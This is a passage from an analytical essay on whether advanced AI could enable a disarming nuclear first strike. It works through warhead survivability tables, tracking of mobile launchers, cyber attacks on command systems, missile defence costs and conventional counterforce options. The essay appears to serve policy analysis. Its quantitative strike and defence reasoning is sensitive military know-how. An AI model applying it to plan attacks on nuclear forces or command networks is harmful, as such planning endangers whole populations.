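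A state that wanted to use an AI lead to dominate its rivals could ordinarily choose peace instead, so Bundy's standard is right for most versions of the claim. Damage limitation becomes more relevant if that state thinks a desperate rival is about to attack. Pimpale suggests that authoritarian governments and countries already at war might be more willing to sacrifice a city or two. Kroenig accepts that China will probably keep some ability to retaliate whatever the United States does. He is defending an American advantage in a nuclear crisis, which is far short of the power to disarm every rival.

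### A 95 per cent strike on three arsenals

Glaser and Fetter gave a range for the point at which reducing damage stops being worthwhile. The lower end is ten medium-sized warheads on ten cities, which could wipe out economic activity in metropolitan areas that produce more than a third of American output. The upper end is 40 equivalent megatons, a unit that accounts for how several small explosions destroy more area than one large explosion of the same total yield.

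The table shows how many warheads would survive a strike that destroyed 95 per cent of them, based on SIPRI's estimates for January 2026. The last two columns show how effective the strike would have to be to leave ten warheads or one. None of the figures accounts for missile defence or for warheads that fail to launch.

| Force | Warheads before | Left after a 95% strike | Effectiveness needed to leave ten | Effectiveness needed to leave one |
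|---|---|---|---|---|
| North Korea | 60 | 3 | 83% | 98.3% |
| China, deployed only | 34 | about 2 | 71% | 97.1% |
| China, whole stockpile | 620 | 31 | 98.4% | 99.8% |
| Russia, deployed only | 1,796 | about 90 | 99.4% | 99.94% |

Against North Korea, supporters of damage limitation could call three surviving warheads a great success. Sauer would call the strike a failure, and so might the governments in Seoul and Tokyo, which would be more likely targets than Washington. More than three warheads could also survive. If all 60 were in separate places and each had a 5 per cent chance of surviving, there would be about a 5 per cent chance that none survived and a 35 per cent chance that four or more did.

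A strike that left Russia with 90 warheads would fail Bundy's test many times over. At 200 kilotons each, those warheads would amount to about 31 equivalent megatons, which is below the upper end of Glaser and Fetter's range. On a narrow reading of McNamara's criterion, Russia would therefore have lost its assured destruction capability, even though it could still hit each of the 90 largest American cities with a warhead. An article in War on the Rocks argues that Russian and Chinese forces are survivable enough that pre-emptive strikes on either would not meaningfully limit the damage to the United States. For Russia at least, that is true of a 95 per cent strike, unless any reduction in deaths counts as meaningful.

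China is the difficult case because it keeps nearly all its warheads in storage. Glaser and Fetter mention one central storage facility and six smaller ones at missile bases. If those seven sites held equal shares of today's undeployed warheads, missing just one would leave more than 80, so 31 is an average that a real strike might never produce. Since stored warheads can't be fired, an attacker who caught China unprepared could come much closer to disarming it than the size of its stockpile suggests. But as China mounted and dispersed more warheads during a crisis, the effectiveness needed to leave only ten would rise from 71 per cent towards 98.

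## Whether intelligence can replace sensors, platforms and weapons

Aschenbrenner describes ways of disarming a rival that range from superhuman hacking, which needs little new hardware, to robot factories that build thousands of interceptors. An AI system could extract more from data an attacker's sensors have already collected, design better sensors and weapons, or run the operation, including pointing the sensors, assigning weapons to targets and breaking into enemy networks. Better analysis and hacking can start as soon as the software works, but the attacker would still have to build and launch a better satellite.

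### What analysis cannot recover

A theorem of information theory, the data-processing inequality, limits what analysis can do. Let X be the true position of a missile launcher, Y everything the attacker's sensors have recorded, and Z the conclusion that an analyst or a computer draws from Y. Then:

I(X; Z) ≤ I(X; Y)

Here I is the mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. Processing can make information about the launcher more usable, or lose some of it, but it can't add any.

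Suppose the launcher is equally likely to be in any of 1,024 squares on a map. Cloud covers half of them when a satellite passes over, and the pictures of the other half show no launcher. That leaves 512 squares. An analyst who picks one has one chance in 512 of being right, and so does a superintelligence, unless it has another source of information. Edward Geist, a researcher at the RAND Corporation, said in an NPR interview carried by KBIA (2023) that a bigger computer can't make up for knowledge you don't have. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) also lists the finite precision of measurements among the limits on what advanced AI could predict and control.

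The inequality is less restrictive than it sounds, because Y includes everything the attacker has ever collected, such as road maps, intercepted radio messages and years of old photographs. Human analysts have probably used only a fraction of this information. Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that the United States probably gathers more data from satellites, aircraft and intercepts than its analysts can process. The United States could also train software to recognise launchers from pictures of them on parade in Beijing. Winter-Levy thinks AI might shrink the search area by orders of magnitude. In the map example, if existing photographs showed that crews only ever used 20 of the 512 squares, the attacker's chance of picking the right one would rise to one in 20 with no new satellite data.

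This is the best argument that intelligence can replace hardware, and it is a good one. But old photographs reveal habits, which a crew can change once it suspects that somebody has noticed them. Even a complete archive doesn't show where a truck has gone since the last picture.

### A launcher forty minutes later

A launcher that drives at 60 km/h can be anywhere within 40 km of its last known position after 40 minutes, an area of about 5,000 square kilometres. If one nuclear warhead destroys launchers within 3 km of its explosion, it covers about 28 square kilometres, and the attacker needs about 180 warheads to be sure of hitting this one truck. In general:

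warheads needed ≈ (v × t / r)²

Here v is the launcher's speed, t is the time between the last sighting and the explosion, and r is the radius that one warhead covers. Because t is squared, halving it cuts the number of warheads needed by three quarters, though never below one.

Suppose the 40 minutes consist of two minutes to relay the picture and the firing order, eight for people to find the launcher in the picture and choose a weapon, and 30 for an ICBM to arrive. AI could cut the eight minutes to almost nothing. The table shows how much this would help and what it would take to do better.

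| Delay | What the attacker has | Area to cover (sq km) | Warheads per launcher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 minutes | Human analysts and an ICBM | 5,000 | about 180 |
| 32 minutes | Instant analysis and an ICBM | 3,200 | about 115 |
| 12 minutes | Instant analysis and a missile from a submarine near the coast | 450 | 16 |
| 2 minutes | Continuous tracking and a weapon already nearby, or one that can change course in flight | 13 | 1 |

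At the 40-minute delay, all 1,770 deployed American warheads would be enough for ten launchers. Instant analysis would raise that to 15. The large reductions in warheads needed per launcher come from faster weapons and continuous tracking, which require submarines close to the enemy's coast, satellites that rarely lose sight of the target, and communication links that the enemy can't jam. A warhead that changes course in flight also needs the launcher's current position, so it depends on the same satellites and links.

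The formula is crude. It ignores the overlap needed to leave no gaps between circles, which would raise the numbers by about a fifth. The numbers would also fall, perhaps by a lot, if it accounted for the fact that launchers can't cross lakes or drive at full speed through forests. Because terrain limits a launcher's movement, AI could also help by predicting where it is likely to go. If the software could rule out nine tenths of the area, the attacker with an ICBM and instant analysis would need about 11 warheads instead of 115.

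The defender can use the same formula. Doubling a launcher's speed quadruples the area it could have reached, and Winter-Levy gave faster driving as an example of a low-tech countermeasure. But a launcher in its garrison isn't moving, so the delay doesn't matter and one warhead is enough. This is why Pimpale prefers an attack in peacetime.

### Using AI to make the hardware cheaper

Pimpale claims that intelligence can make known kinds of satellite, interceptor and guidance system much cheaper, but not that it can replace them. He thinks AI could cut the cost of each unit by orders of magnitude by doing most of the research, systems integration and preparation for production. His scenario, set in the mid-2030s, requires AI that does most programming and routine office work and is getting better at engineering, but it doesn't require superintelligence.

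That makes Pimpale's version easier to believe than one in which a brilliant AI defeats Russia with existing equipment. It also makes his scenario subject to delays that faster thinking doesn't remove. Pimpale concedes that even an infinitely capable AI would stop speeding up research once the work was waiting for experiments. He cites Amdahl's law, a rule from computing that the part of a job you can't speed up limits how much faster the whole job can go. If a ten-year weapons programme spends three years on physical tests, and AI cuts the time for everything else to zero, the programme still takes three years, so no AI, however intelligent, could make it more than about 3.3 times faster without shortening the tests.

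Robots could shorten the tests as well. But a navy that invents a satellite for detecting submarines has to fly it over submarines at sea to learn whether it works. In his chapter for Kreps and colleagues, Fearon adds that a brilliant design for a drone swarm must still pass through factories, production processes and a thousand small policy decisions. The armed forces must then make thousands more decisions before they can use it in war. The people involved often disagree and have information that they don't share. He doubts that AGI could remove all this friction, because economists have proved that some problems of combining many people's preferences have no perfect solution.

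### Is the problem too hard to compute?

Geist's book *Deterrence Under Uncertainty* (2023) is the most detailed argument against an AI-enabled disarming strike. Lonergan (2025), in *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, presents him as more cautious than Hendrycks and colleagues. Geist had sounded more worried in an earlier RAND paper with Andrew Lohn. Its summary, *By 2040, artificial intelligence could upend nuclear stability* (2018), warned that better sensors could expose submarines and mobile missiles to attack.

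In *More Data Is Not the Answer*, a review of Geist's book, Lin (2025) notes that Geist quotes a 1996 prediction by the US Air Force's chief of staff that it would become possible, in the first quarter of the 21st century, to find and target anything that moves on the surface of the earth. That period is over, and outsiders still can't count North Korea's launchers. Geist thinks theoretical computer science explains why such predictions fail, and that they will keep failing however good computers become.

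One of the two reasons Lin gives is that data can be wrong, because a sensor is faulty or an enemy agent has planted a false report. An analyst who suspects this needs a theory of which data to discount, and can't derive it from the same suspect data. If the theory is wrong, the answer may be worse than with no theory at all.

The other reason is computational complexity, which is how quickly the work needed to solve a problem grows as the problem gets bigger. An attacker hunting launchers and submarines has to combine readings from many kinds of sensor into one picture, which engineers call sensor fusion. Many different pictures may fit the same readings. Extra readings rule some of them out, but Geist argues that they also increase the computation needed faster than anyone can add computing power. A general with half an hour to act can't use an answer that takes far longer to compute. Fearon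 reports that Geist thinks even quantum computers might not help.

Tracking identical trucks by satellite illustrates both the strength and the limits of this argument. If a satellite photographs 20 trucks on one pass and 20 on the next, there are more than two billion billion ways to match the first set to the second. A computer can still find the best match almost instantly, using a method that avoids checking them all. If the software has to judge each truck's whole path over three or more passes, nobody knows a method that is fast in every case. But radar engineers track many aircraft at once using shortcuts that usually give a good answer.

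Lin, who admires the book, raises the same objection. These complexity results concern the worst case, which may never occur on a real battlefield. Approximate solutions can also take far less computing than perfect ones. *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016) says that much of AI consists of shortcuts for problems that are intractable in the worst case, although it expects even approximate methods to fail on some problems. Winter-Levy mentioned Geist's claim on 80,000 Hours and said he didn't know if he would go that far.

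Whether an approximation is good enough depends on the kind of error it causes. If the computer draws the search area around a launcher twice as large as necessary, the attacker needs twice as many warheads to cover it. If it mistakes three real launchers for decoys, they survive and can fire, and after an attack on Russia or China their missiles could destroy several of the attacker's cities.

The defender can also make the attacker's tracking problem harder. Missile crews can add decoys, change routes and imitate one another's signals to push the problem towards its worst case. Past success with ordinary tracking problems, such as following traffic for a navigation app, is therefore weaker evidence than it looks that AI could track launchers, because nobody in those cases is trying to evade tracking. The defender's ability to do this doesn't prove that the problem is intractable, however.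 If a government leaves its launchers parked in known garrisons, most of the problem is easy.

Geist and Alvin Moon have since written a paper on the broader question, *What Even Superintelligent Computers Can't Do* (2025), also published by RAND. Fearon cites it for limits set by computational complexity and the laws of physics. According to its subtitle, the paper offers a preliminary framework for identifying limits on AGI, a more modest aim than proving a particular military operation impossible.

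### Better at hiding, too

The more convincing half of Geist's case is about deception. Insight Turkey's *Deterrence under Uncertainty*, another review of the book, describes what Geist calls "fog-of-war machines", which combine faked images, false radio signals, radar deception and physical objects built to fool an enemy's image-recognition software. Geist recommends an "Anti-WOPR", a reference to the military computer that nearly starts a nuclear war in the 1983 film *WarGames*, to keep the enemy's computers from interpreting sensor data correctly. He expects the techniques that might find a hidden submarine to be among the best tools for hiding one, since a navy with a good detector can keep adjusting its decoys until the detector classifies them as submarines.

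Decoys undo some of the benefit of a shorter delay. Even an attacker that can hit any truck within two minutes needs five warheads per launcher instead of one if each launcher has four convincing decoys. Lin adds that the defender has an advantage in testing. It knows its own forces, so it can simulate attacks on them and see which countermeasures work, while the attacker has to guess what those countermeasures are.

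An attacker with a very large AI lead would have better tools than the defender. Its superintelligence might notice that a dummy truck leaves shallow tyre tracks, or that nobody delivers food to it. The defender could add weight and a crew, at increasing expense. But if the decoy is a real launcher with an empty missile canister, the only difference may be something that no satellite can detect. In that case, the data-processing inequality implies that no analysis of the satellite data could reveal it. China's new silos already pose this problem, because repeated satellite photographs of a closed lid don't show whether there is an armed missile underneath.

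Some of the best countermeasures are cheap and don't require AI. On 80,000 Hours, Lalwani mentioned dummy vehicles and netting over roads. A state with a weaker economy can afford these, but it must start in time and not carelessly give its decoys away.

### Fearon's bounds

Fearon suggests asking what a superintelligence could not do, because nobody can usefully list everything it could do. He offers several bounds on its abilities and admits that they aren't tight.

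The laws of physics are one limit on what AGI could do. Fearon's example is that it won't invent faster-than-light travel. But physics rules out very little that an attacker would need, since no law prevents a satellite from following a truck. It restricts the attacker more at sea, because water blocks radar, and in a missile strike, because an ICBM takes half an hour to reach its target.

Fearon's argument from randomisation is stronger. If a general privately flips a coin to choose among several plans, AGI can't know the choice before the order goes out. Predicting the flip would require detailed information about the coin and the hand, which AGI wouldn't have. A missile crew can likewise roll a die to choose among six tunnels. Unless a drone or other sensor detects which tunnel the truck enters, the attacker must hit all six to be sure of destroying the missile, and hitting only one leaves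 a five in six chance of missing. Fewer tunnels would give less protection.

The last bound is missing information about complicated events. Fearon doubts that AGI could predict whether the United States and China will be at war in 2028, any more than it could predict next week's lottery numbers. The number of interactions that affect the outcome grows too fast, and most of them are invisible. An attacker would find it hard to predict, for example, how a frightened colonel would react when his radio went dead. A computer model could estimate the odds, and AGI might improve the model. But there are no past trials of a disarming strike to check such estimates against, so it would be hard to tell a good forecast from a misleading one.

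These bounds cover surprise, concealment and human reactions, but they leave much open. For example, they don't rule out AGI finding a launcher whose crew is predictable, or breaking into a computer whose owner hasn't updated it.

### Hacking the command system

Intelligence comes closest to being sufficient in a cyber attack on nuclear command, control and communications (NC3). The attacker needs skill, computers and access to the network, but no new satellites or missiles. The data-processing inequality also limits this kind of attack less, because an intruder can collect information inside the network that no outside sensor could have recorded. On 80,000 Hours, Winter-Levy called cyber attack the most plausible way for AI to threaten NC3 and also the hardest to assess.

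An intruder could blind the sensors that detect missile launches, which might give fast weapons the extra minutes they need. It could also block or corrupt the order to retaliate, or damage the weapons themselves, as the Stuxnet worm damaged centrifuges at an Iranian uranium enrichment plant. Fearon thinks disabling the command system would work only temporarily, so the attacker would then have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government. Damage to the weapons would probably be temporary too, although repairs could take a long time.

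Fearon proposed the obvious defence, an air gap, which physically separates the command system from outside networks. He assumes that nuclear systems already have air gaps to a significant degree and wants governments to apply them more rigorously. Malware can still cross an air gap. Stuxnet got into a plant that had no internet connection, probably on a USB stick, and a superhuman hacker could try to trick or blackmail an employee into carrying something in. But the attacker would need to find a person, a supplier or a spare part instead of working entirely from a data centre.

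Parts of the command system have to use radio, since a submarine on patrol can't be reached by cable. Fearon suggests protecting these links with strong encryption and printed tables of random codes. If the sender and receiver share a secret random key as long as the message and use it only once, an intercepted message reveals nothing about its contents except perhaps their length. Even a superhuman AI could not decode it without stealing the key. An enemy could still jam the signal, but would need physical transmitters in the right places.

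Redundancy makes the attacker's task even harder. Winter-Levy said that states build their command systems from multiple networks that use different frequencies and software, and that parts of them may not be digital. If an attacker had a 90 per cent chance of blocking each of five independent channels, at least one would stay open 41 per cent of the time. This calculation fails if all five share a flaw, and a superhuman hacker should excel at finding obscure software flaws. This is a good reason to keep some old equipment that has no software.

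The intruder also has to stay hidden. Winter-Levy pointed out that attacking such a system would probably require access over a long period, and the victim might find the intruder and interpret the intrusion as the start of a nuclear attack. A routine update could also remove the vulnerability the day before the attacker needed it. The attacker can't rehearse on the real network, and the accuracy of any replica is limited by what the attacker knows about a secret system.

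Suppose the attack works anyway, and the capital can't send orders to anyone. Britain's letters of last resort, which are sealed instructions to its submarine commanders, and Russia's Perimeter system exist for roughly this situation. The attacker can't read the letters, which are kept in safes aboard the submarines, so it doesn't know whether silencing London would prevent retaliation or cause it. To be confident of preventing retaliation, it would have to forge whatever signals the commander checks to confirm that Britain is still there, and keep doing so until it found his submarine. Perimeter poses a similar problem on land, because an attacker would have to disable it as well as the ordinary chain of command.

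These fallbacks are the best argument against the idea that hacking alone could disarm a nuclear power, at least for the two countries known to have them. A state without them would be more exposed, because its forces might go hours without orders. An attacker would find it much easier to hunt those forces down during those hours than to hit everything at once, but would still need sensors and weapons.

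They also carry risks. Winter-Levy warned that giving launch authority to lower-ranking officers, as a government might do if it feared losing contact with them, makes accidents more likely. Horowitz (2026), writing in the *Texas National Security Review*, argues that states less confident in their second strike seem more likely to adopt AI in dangerous ways that could let a conflict escalate at machine speed. A government that fears superhuman hackers may therefore want an automatic system for retaliation, but a communications failure can trigger any system that treats silence from the capital as a sign of attack.

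## Whether missile defence could stop what survives

A disarming strike on a large arsenal would probably miss some weapons, so the attacker would also want a missile defence to stop any retaliation. This defence would only have to stop the surviving missiles, not a full attack. Pimpale's scenario includes tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit for this purpose.

### How a strike and a defence combine

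Let p be the chance that the strike destroys each missile, and d the chance that the defence stops each one that survives. A missile gets through only if both fail. For n missiles with one warhead each:

chance that nothing arrives = [1 − (1 − p)(1 − d)]ⁿ

If the victim has 100 missiles, p is 95 per cent and d is 90 per cent, the chance that nothing arrives is about 61 per cent. With the strike alone, it is 0.6 per cent. With the defence alone, all 100 missiles could be launched and about ten would get through. The table varies the size of the force and keeps p and d the same.

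| Missiles before the strike | Nothing arrives, strike alone | Nothing arrives, strike and defence | Average number arriving with both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 36% | 90% | 0.1 |
| 100 | 0.6% | 61% | 0.5 |
| 300 | almost 0 | 22% | 1.5 |
| 1,796 (Russia's deployed warheads, if each had its own missile) | almost 0 | 0.01% | 9 |

In his chapter for Kreps and colleagues, Fearon treats a disarming strike and a near-perfect defence as separate ways to escape nuclear deterrence, and he doubts that either will work. But a state could combine an imperfect version of each. To have a 95 per cent chance of escaping retaliation from 100 missiles, a state with no defence would need a 99.95 per cent chance of destroying each one in its strike. With a defence that stopped 99 per cent of the missiles that survived, it would need only a 95 per cent chance of destroying each one.

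A 61 per cent chance of stopping every warhead is still poor when a city is at stake. It leaves a 30 per cent chance that one warhead arrives and a 9 per cent chance that two or more do. The American Physical Society's *Strategic Ballistic Missile Defense* (2025), a study by a panel of physicists and engineers, estimates that a single warhead over a major American city could kill a million people.

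The formula also assumes that each missile's fate is independent of the others', but interceptors are likely to fail together, because if the victim's decoys fool one, they will probably fool the rest. If there is a 30 per cent chance that this happens and the defence stops nothing, the chance of escaping retaliation falls from 61 to 43 per cent. About five warheads arrive if the defence fails in this way.

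The value of d is also not constant, because a defence can run out of interceptors. The United States has 44 ground-based interceptors against intercontinental missiles, according to the Atlantic Council's *Golden Dome needs a price tag and a clear objective to succeed*. If each had an even chance of hitting, the defence would have to fire four at every warhead to stop more than 90 per cent of them, and it would run out after 11 warheads. The 44 interceptors would be enough for the five survivors in the example but far too few for 100.

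A defence that fails against a full attack might cope with the remnant of an arsenal that survives a first strike. The remnant might also be badly organised, with crews firing at different times because they had lost contact with headquarters. *Golden Dome Is Technologically and Financially Infeasible* (Lamb and Grego, 2026) lists such "ragged retaliation" among the smaller attacks that a limited defence might try to stop. But a remnant can be large, because a submarine at sea is the kind of target that a strike is most likely to miss, and Lamb and Grego put the load of one Russian submarine at 16 missiles with about 100 warheads.

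### Three chances to intercept a missile

An intercontinental missile takes about 40 minutes to fly from North Korea to Boston. Its engines burn for the first three to five minutes, which is called the boost phase. The warhead then coasts through space for 20 to 30 minutes, the midcourse phase. The terminal phase begins when the warhead re-enters the atmosphere, less than a minute before it lands.

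The American interceptors in Alaska and California try to hit warheads in midcourse, while they coast through space. The interceptors have the most time then, and the warhead follows a predictable path under gravity. But without air, a light balloon follows the same path as a heavy warhead, and one missile can release many balloons. The attacker can even put the warhead inside one of them. Wright (2026), in *Space-based Missile Defense*, says that decades of work haven't solved this problem, and that moving the interceptors into space wouldn't solve it.

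Air slows a decoy balloon much more than a warhead, so the defence can tell them apart once they enter the atmosphere. By then it has only seconds left, so its interceptors must already be close to the place they protect. A country could defend its capital and some bases this way, but defending every large city would take a great many interceptor sites.

Interception in the boost phase avoids the decoys and can stop all of a missile's warheads at once. The target is a large rocket with a bright exhaust plume. Destroying the rocket probably wouldn't destroy the warheads. They could fall short of their targets and still explode, though this might save the intended city.

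The difficulty for interceptors in orbit is reaching a missile before its engines stop burning. If the engines burn for three minutes and the defence needs the first minute to detect the launch and choose an interceptor, two minutes remain. In that time, an interceptor whose rocket can change its speed by 4 km per second can get at most 480 km away from where its orbit would have taken it. A circle of that radius covers about a seven-hundredth of the earth's surface. Interceptors outside it are too far away to help, and they can't wait over the launch site, because satellites in low orbit circle the earth roughly every 90 minutes.

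The Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which analyses costs for Congress, made a more detailed calculation in May 2026. It assumed that 20 interceptors must always be within reach of a regional adversary's launch sites, enough for two shots at each of ten missiles. TWZ's *7,800 Interceptors In Space At Core Of $1.2 Trillion Golden Dome Cost* reports that this would take 7,800 satellites, of which about one in 390 would be usable at any given time. Air drag would bring each one down after about five years, so maintaining the constellation for 20 years would take roughly 30,000.

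At the same ratio, 30,000 interceptors in orbit could engage about 38 missiles launched together from one region. Pimpale's "tens of thousands" would therefore be a plausible defence against what survived a first strike, but hopeless against Russia's whole force. The defender would do better if the retaliatory launches were spread out, because new interceptors come into range every few minutes and missiles fired from different oceans would meet different interceptors.

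FPRI's *Nothing New Under the Golden Dome* (2026) points out that cheap rockets have removed some of the obstacles that stopped Brilliant Pebbles, a similar American plan from the 1980s. SpaceX's Starlink network already has more than 10,000 satellites. But launches are no longer the main expense. CBO assumed a price of $500 per kilogram, lower than today's, and found that launches would make up less than 5 per cent of the cost of the interceptor layer.

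### Golden Dome

In January 2025 President Trump ordered a defence of the United States against missiles from any adversary, including Russia and China. The programme, now called Golden Dome, has since adopted narrower goals. According to the Arms Control Association's *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks* (2026), General Michael Guetlein, who runs the programme, said in September that it would prioritise defending against surprise attacks on American leaders and attacks by rogue states. The first stage, due by 2028, will connect existing systems. The second, due by 2035, depends on new technology such as directed-energy weapons.

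Guetlein puts the cost at $185 billion over ten years. CBO estimates that a system broadly matching Trump's original order would cost $1.2 trillion over 20 years in 2026 dollars. Orbiting interceptors make up 60 per cent of that total. The two estimates cover different periods and probably different systems. Guetlein says CBO "is not estimating what I'm building", but the Pentagon has refused to give CBO the briefings it would need to estimate his system.

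The orbiting interceptors may never enter service. Twelve contractors passed the first ground tests this summer, and flight tests begin in 2027. In MeriTalk's *CBO Estimates Golden Dome Could Cost $1.2 Trillion Over 20 Years*, Guetlein says the interceptors won't go into production if they prove unaffordable. SpacePolicyOnline's *CBO Estimates Golden Dome at $1.2 Trillion, Space-Based Interceptors Biggest Cost* reports that only $398 million of the roughly $17.5 billion requested for Golden Dome in 2027 is in the regular budget. The rest depends on a separate bill, and the Senate majority leader now thinks that bill is unlikely to provide the money.

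CBO's hypothetical system is more capable than anything the Pentagon has committed to. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Golden Dome Could Cost $1.2 Trillion Over 20 Years, CBO Says* lists three more layers below the satellites, including 180 long-range interceptors at three ground sites. CBO expects this system to handle an attack by North Korea or a small attack by Russia or China, but it expects a full Russian or Chinese attack to overwhelm the system.

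Decoys might defeat the defence even against a salvo from a single Russian submarine. If the satellites stopped ten of its 16 missiles, the other six would release about 38 warheads. With 180 interceptors, the ground sites could fire four at each warhead, which looks adequate. But if each warhead came with nine convincing decoys, there would be about 380 objects, too many for the sites to fire even one interceptor at each.

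The American Physical Society's study examined the much easier task of stopping one North Korean missile, or ten fired in quick succession, and excluded multiple and manoeuvring warheads. It concluded that American capabilities are low and will probably stay low for 15 years. A first strike that destroyed 95 per cent of a 200-missile force would also leave about ten missiles, so the finding applies to what survives such a strike as well as to North Korea. The forecast would be less reliable if AI compressed decades of research into those 15 years.

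### What AI could improve

On 80,000 Hours, Winter-Levy said AI could help missile defence by predicting a missile's path better, speeding up decisions after a launch, comparing readings from many sensors to pick out the warheads, and helping to design lighter interceptors. AI might also make each interceptor cheaper.

Faster decisions would help most in the boost phase. In the example above, cutting the time for detection and decision from one minute to 30 seconds would extend an interceptor's reach from 480 to 600 km. Each satellite would then cover 56 per cent more area, so the defence would need about a third fewer satellites.

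Lighter interceptors would help even more. In 2025 the contractor Booz Allen Hamilton proposed a $25 billion system called Brilliant Swarms, whose satellites would weigh only 40 to 80 kg each. Wright estimates that the kill vehicle, the part that homes in on the missile and hits it, would weigh about 30 kg without its fuel and tanks. By the standard rocket equation, accelerating 30 kg by 4 km per second takes a starting mass of about 114 kg if the exhaust leaves at 3 km per second. That is more than the proposed satellites would weigh, even without the rocket's structure or the fuel for manoeuvring. Each kilogram cut from the kill vehicle would save nearly four in orbit. Wright warns that with present technology a lighter vehicle would have weaker thrusters and miss more often. AI might solve this kind of engineering problem.

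The victim can also improve its missiles. Wright cites US Defense Department studies showing that a long-range missile could burn out in less than a minute. Against a one-minute burn, the defence that takes 30 seconds to decide would have only 30 seconds left to reach the missile. That cuts the interceptor's range from 600 km to 120 km and the area it covers by a factor of 25. The interceptor would use up much of that range coming down from orbit. Replacing a country's missiles would take time, but designing faster-burning ones doesn't require superintelligence.

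Hopes for AI in missile defence are highest for telling decoys from warheads, but the evidence for this is also the thinnest. Software learns to distinguish them from examples recorded during the other side's missile tests. Winter-Levy pointed out that a country can hide its decoys or alter its tests to mislead observers. For instance, it might make its test decoys wobble in a way that its wartime decoys don't. The software would then score well on every recorded test but fail in a real attack. A superintelligence could suspect the trick, but it wouldn't learn from this what the real decoys looked like. And if a warhead inside a balloon has the same heat signature and radar echo as an empty balloon, the sensor data can't be used to tell them apart.

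Better sensors could overcome this by measuring something the balloon doesn't hide, such as how the object moves when a laser or a puff of gas pushes it. That again requires getting hardware to the right place within minutes.

### Weapons that don't come by ballistic missile

Fearon argues that even a perfect missile defence would leave cities vulnerable, because there are other ways to deliver a nuclear weapon. Some of these still use a large rocket. A hypersonic glider separates from its rocket and manoeuvres through the upper atmosphere, below the height at which midcourse interceptors work. An orbital bombardment weapon flies partway around the earth before coming down, so it can approach from a direction that the radars don't cover. But both have a boost phase like any other missile, and both have to survive the strike before they can be launched.

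Other weapons never leave the atmosphere, such as the cruise missiles and uncrewed underwater vehicles that the American Physical Society mentions. Russia has developed Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that can supposedly travel thousands of miles. Fearon thinks Russia did so partly because of its fears about American missile defence and the US withdrawal in 2002 from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which had limited both countries' defences. He says Russia could carry Poseidon on submarines or possibly hide it on the seabed.

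At 100 km/h, a Poseidon torpedo would need more than two days to cross the Atlantic. It could still deter an attack, since retaliation doesn't have to be quick, but the other side would have time to hunt for it. Poseidon also threatens only places near the coast, and a strike that destroyed a submarine in port would destroy any torpedoes aboard. Public evidence doesn't show how reliably Poseidon works.

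Smuggled bombs avoid most of these problems. A state could hide small nuclear devices in a rival's cities years in advance, where they would survive a strike on the state's own territory and bypass the rival's missile defence. Fearon notes that Ukraine smuggled drones deep into Russia for its 2025 attack on Russian airfields.

Fearon's comparison with drug smuggling understates the risk of smuggling bombs. Traffickers can tolerate losing shipments, but a government caught with a nuclear bomb in a foreign city might start the war it was trying to deter. If the rival had a 5 per cent chance of finding each bomb, it would have a 64 per cent chance of finding at least one of 20. AI could raise those odds by searching shipping records and intercepted messages, and ordinary spies might learn about the plan from the people who ran it.

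Even so, such weapons don't have to be reliable to matter. If the rival in the first example had five of these devices as well as its 100 missiles, and the striking state had an 80 per cent chance of stopping each device, the striking state's chance of suffering no nuclear explosion would drop from 61 to 20 per cent. It would also have to guess its chance of stopping each device and how many there were, since a rival could falsely claim to have hidden bombs. Fearon says he can't see how anything short of near-universal mind control could guarantee success against all of these methods. A reckless government might not insist on a guarantee, but it would have little basis for calculating the risk.

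This extra deterrence would carry serious risks. A bomb in a rented warehouse needs a guardian who can set it off after losing contact with his own capital, and who won't sell it, defect or panic at a false report. The strike on his country might block a signal to detonate, but letting him act without one would allow him to start a nuclear war alone. An accidental explosion would be just as dangerous, because the country where it happened would have no obvious way of knowing it was an accident.

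## Disarming nuclear forces with conventional missiles and drones

In 2025, Ukraine used drones smuggled into Russia to destroy nuclear-capable bombers with conventional explosives. A conventional disarming strike would not break the nuclear taboo, which is the last of Pimpale's six requirements, and would spread little or no fallout over neighbouring countries, which may be the attacker's allies. Seitz and Sukin (2025), in *Deemphasizing Nuclear Weapons in Nuclear Deterrence*, note that American Cold War plans to use nuclear weapons along the border between the two Koreas would probably have exposed Seoul to radiation. They quote President Eisenhower's admission that South Korea and Taiwan "do not wish to be defended by nuclear weapons".

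A president who would never order a nuclear first strike might order a conventional one. That would strengthen the claim that superhuman AI could nullify second-strike capability, which is weak on whether a leader would accept the consequences of a strike. But the strike would be harder to carry out with conventional weapons.

### What ordinary explosives can destroy

Parked bombers and truck-mounted launchers are soft targets, because a small explosion can ruin a fuel tank or a missile canister. But a moving launcher is much harder to destroy with conventional warheads than with nuclear ones. If a conventional warhead wrecks a launcher within 30 metres, and a nuclear warhead does so within 3 km, as assumed earlier, the conventional warhead covers one ten-thousandth of the area. An attacker whose information about a truck's location was 40 minutes old would need about 1.8 million conventional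 warheads to be sure of hitting it, compared with 180 nuclear ones.

The weapon therefore has to find the truck itself, and drones might do this well. A drone that flies at 100 km/h and scans a strip 1 km wide covers 100 square kilometres in an hour. Fifty could search all 5,000 square kilometres in that time, though trees and netting could hide the truck. An hour is also long enough for the crew to receive an order and fire.

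Missile silos are hardened against attack, but a conventional missile's accuracy can make up for its smaller explosion. Snyder (2024), in *Assessing the Lethality of Conventional Weapons against Strategic Missile Silos*, compared the ground shock from nuclear explosions at the surface with that from conventional explosions underground. He calculated that an American long-range cruise missile typically has well over a 90 per cent chance of destroying a silo, about the same as an American nuclear ballistic missile. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Russian nuclear forces, 2026* (2026) lists 126 Russian missiles in silos. If each cruise missile had a 90 per cent chance of destroying its target, firing two at each silo would leave one or two silos intact on average.

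At sea, the switch to conventional weapons changes little, because an ordinary torpedo can sink a missile submarine once it is found. Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that the US Navy was quite good at tracking Soviet submarines between the 1960s and the 1980s. Soviet submarines were noisier than American ones and had to pass through narrow waters, such as the gap between Greenland, Iceland and Britain, to reach the open ocean. But he said the navy was never good enough at tracking them to carry out a disarming strike.

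Command bunkers 700 metres down can survive a nuclear hit, so conventional bombs could at most block their entrances and cut their cables.

### Operation Spiderweb

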